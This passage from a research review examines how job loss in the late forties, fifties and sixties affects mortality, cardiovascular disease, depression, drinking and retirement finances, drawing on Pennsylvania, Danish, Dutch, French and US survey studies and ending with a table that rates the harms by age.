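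The older men also had less future pay to lose. The same researchers estimate that a layoff cost a man of 30 about 12 percent of his lifetime earnings and a man of 55 about 4 percent.

### Smaller percentages, more deaths

The smaller percentage increases at older ages can still mean more deaths. Suppose that in a normal year about 20 of every 10,000 men aged 40 die, and about 120 of every 10,000 men aged 62. In the second and third years after a layoff, the Pennsylvania estimates imply 24 extra deaths a year per 10,000 younger men (121 percent of 20) and 46 per 10,000 older men (38 percent of 120). The Danish closures also caused more extra deaths among older men than among younger men.

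Men displaced at younger ages still lose more years of life, because each death comes earlier and the higher risk lasts longer. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate a loss in life expectancy of 1.5 years for a man displaced at 40 and 1.3 years for a man displaced at 55.

### Dutch men aged 45 to 59

The most direct evidence on men in their late forties and fifties comes from the Netherlands. In *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality*, Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2015) studied men aged 45 to 59 who had worked for the same firm for at least five years. They compared about 8,400 job losses caused by sudden firm closures between 2003 and 2005 with about 841,000 yearly records of men who kept their jobs. They excluded firms that had already shrunk by a fifth or more, so few of the men could have expected the closure.

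Closure raised men's chance of dying within five years by 34 percent, from about 1.8 percent to 2.4 percent. That is 60 extra deaths per 10,000 men, with a margin of error from about 25 to 94. Of those 60 deaths, 22 came in the first year, when the risk of dying rose by 86 percent.

The Dutch study also partly answers the objection that workers at failing firms were already less healthy. In the four years before the closures, 1.05 percent of workers at the closing firms died, compared with 0.88 percent at other firms. Bloemen and colleagues estimated a rise in mortality of 0.83 percentage points when they ignored such differences between firms. Adjusting for them reduced the estimate by about a quarter.

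Their data include the cause of each death.

| Cause of death | Extra deaths per 10,000 men in five years | Relative change | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 60 | +34% | No |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 25 | +53% | No |
| Stroke and related disease (part of the row above) | 9 | +153% | No |
| Cancer | 24 | +25% | Borderline |
| Alcohol-related disease | 5 | +228% | Yes |
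| Suicide | 1 | +11% | Yes |
| Accidents and other external causes | −4 | −68% | No |

The rise in circulatory deaths is almost the same as the 54 percent found over four years in Denmark, and both studies attribute it to stress. The cancer result is harder to interpret. Bloemen and colleagues think that some of the men smoked more, because deaths from cancers they class as smoking-related rose. But the dataset has only 36 deaths in that category. It has 1,424 deaths from cancers of the chest organs, which include lung cancer, and these barely rose. Most cancers that kill within five years of a closure also began growing before it, so smoking after the closure probably explains little of the cancer result.

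The main result depends on how long the men in the sample had held their jobs. Adding men with only one to five years in the job reduced the effect to 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Among men with at least ten years' service, the effect was 0.75 points. Long-serving workers therefore seem to be most at risk, although the effect in Brazil didn't depend on length of service.

Mortality rose by only 0.11 points among Dutch workers whose firms went bankrupt, although they rarely received severance pay and so might have been expected to fare worse than workers from other closures. The sample of about 1,550 was too small to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

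### Do the Dutch and American results conflict?

The two studies seem to disagree about age. In Pennsylvania, the percentage effect on mortality was smaller for older men, while Bloemen and colleagues found that closure raised the chance of death by 0.58 percentage points both for men under 52 and for men aged 52 to 59.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures the effect on mortality. The Dutch study reports it in percentage points, while the Pennsylvania study reports it as a percentage increase. Older men already have a higher risk of death, so the same rise in percentage points is a smaller percentage increase for them, which is the pattern in Pennsylvania. The Dutch sample also stops at age 59, and the long-run effect in Pennsylvania disappeared only for men displaced at 60 or later.

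The Pennsylvania coefficients imply a larger rise in mortality over the first five years, roughly 70 percent for a man displaced at 50 and 50 percent for a man displaced at 57, compared with 34 percent in the Netherlands. Generous benefits may partly explain the smaller Dutch rise. Dutch workers with such long careers could draw 70 percent of their final wage for up to five years, and many also received severance pay. Earlier ill health may also explain part of the gap, since the Dutch estimate was 46 percent without the adjustment for differences between firms. Dutch mortality still rose substantially despite these benefits, which suggests that lost pay was not the main cause.

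The Danish results fit less well, because extra deaths were three times as common among men in their fifties as among those in their forties. But the margin of error on the Dutch estimate for men aged 52 to 59 runs from 6 to 109 extra deaths per 10,000, so the estimate is compatible with the Danish figure.

*Job destruction, disability and mortality* (Lengagne 2022, preliminary draft) compared everyone at French workplaces that cut more than a quarter of their staff with similar workers elsewhere. Among people aged 40 to 60, the chance of dying within four years rose by 0.40 percentage points, or 40 percent. This probably understates the effect on people who lost their jobs, because the estimate includes people who kept theirs. Among people under 40, death rates in the two groups looked similar.

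Men who lose their jobs in their late forties and fifties face a rise in mortality, probably 40 to 100 extra deaths per 10,000 over the first four or five years after the job loss. The evidence for men past 60 comes almost entirely from Pennsylvania, and there is very little evidence for women in either age group. The Dutch study left women out because too few met its requirements for steady, well-paid work.

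### Depression after a late job loss

The Health and Retirement Study has interviewed a national sample of Americans over 50 every two years since 1992. It records people's health before and after a job loss, which payroll records don't, but it includes few people who lost jobs.

Brand, Levy and Gallo (2007), in *Effects of Layoffs and Plant Closings on Depression Among Older Workers*, used the survey to follow 4,692 people who were working in 1992, when they were aged 51 to 61. They counted how many of eight symptoms, such as loneliness or restless sleep, each person reported. With earlier symptoms accounted for, people who had been laid off reported an average of 0.2 more symptoms than people who had not, and those whose workplace had closed reported 0.3 more. These average differences are small, but a few people could still have become seriously depressed.

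The researchers had expected layoffs to do more harm than closures, because workers whom an employer picks out may blame themselves. They found this among men. Among women, only closures raised depression, and that result was only borderline significant after the researchers adjusted for education, health and other differences. The groups were small (107 men and 130 women had experienced a closure), so the difference between the sexes may be due to chance. Being out of work explained about 30 percent of the effect of a layoff and 15 percent of the effect of a closure, so finding a new job may not undo all the harm.

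Another analysis of the same survey, *Does Job Loss Cause Ill Health?* (Salm, 2009), looked only at people whose employer had closed and found no effect of job loss on several measures of physical and mental health. Salm concluded that unemployed people could be in worse health because illness leads to job loss.

Research on involuntary retirement supports both explanations. *Involuntary Retirement and Depression Among Adults* combined four studies and found that people who had retired involuntarily had 1.31 times the risk of depression of people still working. It also combined six studies that found depressed people were 1.70 times as likely as others to retire involuntarily. Depression therefore contributes to early exit at least as much as it results from it.

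Job loss seems to have a weaker effect near retirement age. *Labor market exit around retirement age in Sweden* found slightly more purchases of psychotropic drugs, such as antidepressants, among older workers who left during downsizing or a closure. It questions the common practice of offering older staff early retirement first when a firm needs to shrink, since some may feel they have no choice.

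### Heart attacks, strokes and drinking

*The impact of late career job loss on myocardial infarction and stroke* (Gallo, Teng and colleagues, 2006) used the American survey to follow 4,301 workers for ten years from 1992, when they were 51 to 61. The 582 who lost a job in a layoff or closure had 2.48 times the hazard of a heart attack and 2.43 times the hazard of a stroke, compared with people still in work. The estimates allow for age and other risk factors, including smoking and high blood pressure where they made a difference.

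These ratios are based on 23 heart attacks and 13 strokes among the people who lost jobs. If job loss caused the whole difference, it caused about 22 of these 36 events, or nearly 4 for every 100 people displaced. The margins of error are wide, with ratios from 1.5 to 4.1 for heart attacks and from 1.2 to 5.0 for strokes.

The true effect is probably smaller than the study's estimate. Among people who never lost a job, the study counted only the 63 of 179 heart attacks that happened while they were still employed. Workers with failing health may retire before a heart attack and so drop out of this comparison group, while displaced workers with failing health stay in the analysis because they are already out of work. The study therefore compares people who lost jobs with people healthy enough to keep working.

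Repeated job losses may add to the risk of heart attack, which matters if the same person loses more than one job to AI. *Job Loss Raises Cardiovascular Risk* (Koutnik-Fotopoulos, 2013) describes a study lasting nearly 20 years in which multiple job losses predicted heart attacks.

Physical measurements from the survey give a smaller estimate. *The effect of job loss on health* found worse readings after layoffs but not after closures, most clearly in a blood test that shows average blood sugar over several months. It uses these readings to predict that a layoff could raise yearly mortality by about 10 percent, but it did not count actual deaths.

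The survey found no harm after closures, but its samples are too small to confirm or contradict the Dutch and Danish results. At the Dutch rate, we would expect fewer than one extra death in five years among the 107 men in the depression study whose workplaces closed.

Job loss also seems to make existing drinking and weight problems worse. In *The effect of job loss on overweight and drinking*, Deb, Gallo and colleagues found that the people most likely to drink more or gain weight after losing a job were those who already drank too much or were overweight.

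Downsizing may also harm older workers who keep their jobs. In *Employer downsizing and older workers’ health*, people at shrinking firms were more likely to have symptoms of depression, to be diagnosed with stroke, and to be diagnosed with arthritis. Arthritis is a less obvious result of stress at work, so their health may have differed before the downsizing.

### Leaving work for good

Older people are much less likely than younger ones to find work again after a layoff. In Brand and colleagues' sample, only 41 percent of men and 49 percent of women whose workplaces had closed were working again by the next interview. The researchers cite evidence that many displaced workers in their late fifties and early sixties retire early instead of taking a worse job. Some of these workers would soon have retired anyway, so early retirement isn't always a harm.

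Illness also pushes many people out of work. *Associations of sociodemographic, health, and work-related factors with early long-term economic inactivity* followed 3,450 older workers in England. About 20 percent left work early and for the long term, and 31 percent of those said health was at least part of the reason. Comparing early retirees with people still at work therefore exaggerates the harm of leaving.

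Displaced workers' sources of income depend on which benefits are open to them. Studies in Norway found that downsizing led more people to claim disability pensions. Lengagne found a small fall in claims in France, and suggests that people with disabling conditions claimed unemployment benefit instead because it paid more. French unemployment benefit replaced about 67 percent of a typical worker's pay and lasted up to three years for older workers, while a disability pension paid 30 to 50 percent of earlier earnings. In the Netherlands, men under 60 could not take early retirement straight after losing a job, but the oldest could live on unemployment benefit for much of the time until their pension. They earned no further occupational pension rights in the meantime.

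In the United States, state unemployment benefits usually last six months or less, Social Security retirement benefits start no earlier than 62, and Medicare starts at 65. Someone who loses a job at 56 and can't find another may have to live on savings for years unless they qualify for disability insurance.

A fairly small loss of lifetime earnings can therefore greatly reduce retirement savings. In an invented example, a woman of 57 has saved $200,000 and plans to add $10,000 a year until she is 65, which would give her $280,000 before interest. She loses her job, spends $30,000 a year from her savings for two years, and then finds a job that lets her save only $5,000 a year for the remaining six. She retires with $170,000 before interest, about 40 percent less than she had planned. A younger worker with the same setback would have decades to rebuild the savings.

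Many older Americans also lose their health insurance with the job, just as their risk of serious illness is rising. Sullivan and von Wachter could not measure how much this contributed to the deaths in Pennsylvania. It can't be the main reason mortality rose by about a third in Denmark and the Netherlands, where losing a job did not mean losing access to a doctor. But losing insurance could make a heart condition more dangerous for a 58-year-old American than for a Dutch worker of the same age.

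### Rating the harms

In the table below, "likely" means that the harm would probably be clearly more common among displaced workers than among similar workers who kept their jobs, even if most displaced workers would not suffer it. "Unlikely" means that any increase would probably be too small to notice.

| Harm | Late forties and fifties | Sixty and over | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
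|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting income loss | Likely | Likely, but for fewer years | Pennsylvania earnings records, re-employment rates | Strong |
| Early exit from work | Possible before 55, likely after | Likely | Re-employment rates by age | Strong, though some would have retired anyway |
| Depression | Likely, usually mild | Possible | Health and Retirement Study, Danish hospital records | Moderate, with conflicting results after closures |
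| Suicide | Possible | Unlikely | Danish closures, American county layoffs | Moderate to 55, weak after |
| Cardiovascular death | Likely among men | Possible | Dutch and Danish closures | Strong for men under 60, weak for others |
| Alcohol-related illness | Likely among heavy drinkers, unlikely among others | Possible among heavy drinkers | Danish and Swedish hospital records | Moderate |
| Drug death | Possible where drug deaths are already common | Unlikely | American car plant closures and robots | Weak, from comparisons of places |
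| Divorce | Possible | Unlikely | Norwegian and Swedish closures | Moderate overall, weak for older couples |
| Crime | Unlikely | Unlikely | Low arrest rates at these ages | Moderate, but no direct test over 50 |

Suicide is the hardest harm to rate. It rose after the Danish closures and, among Americans aged 45 to 54, after mass layoffs. The Dutch study found almost no increase among men aged 45 to 59, but its margin of error is wide enough that the rate could have doubled. Even in Denmark, suicide accounted for far fewer of the extra deaths than circulatory disease did.

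The ratings for drug deaths and crime would be higher for younger people, because overdoses rose most among young men after the car plants closed, and police arrest young people far more often than older people.

The ratings for deaths apply mainly to men. The Finnish study of couples found no extra deaths among displaced women, but it covers women only up to age 49. An older woman who lives alone also has no partner's pay or pension to fall back on. For her, the better-supported risks are lower income, forced early retirement and depression.
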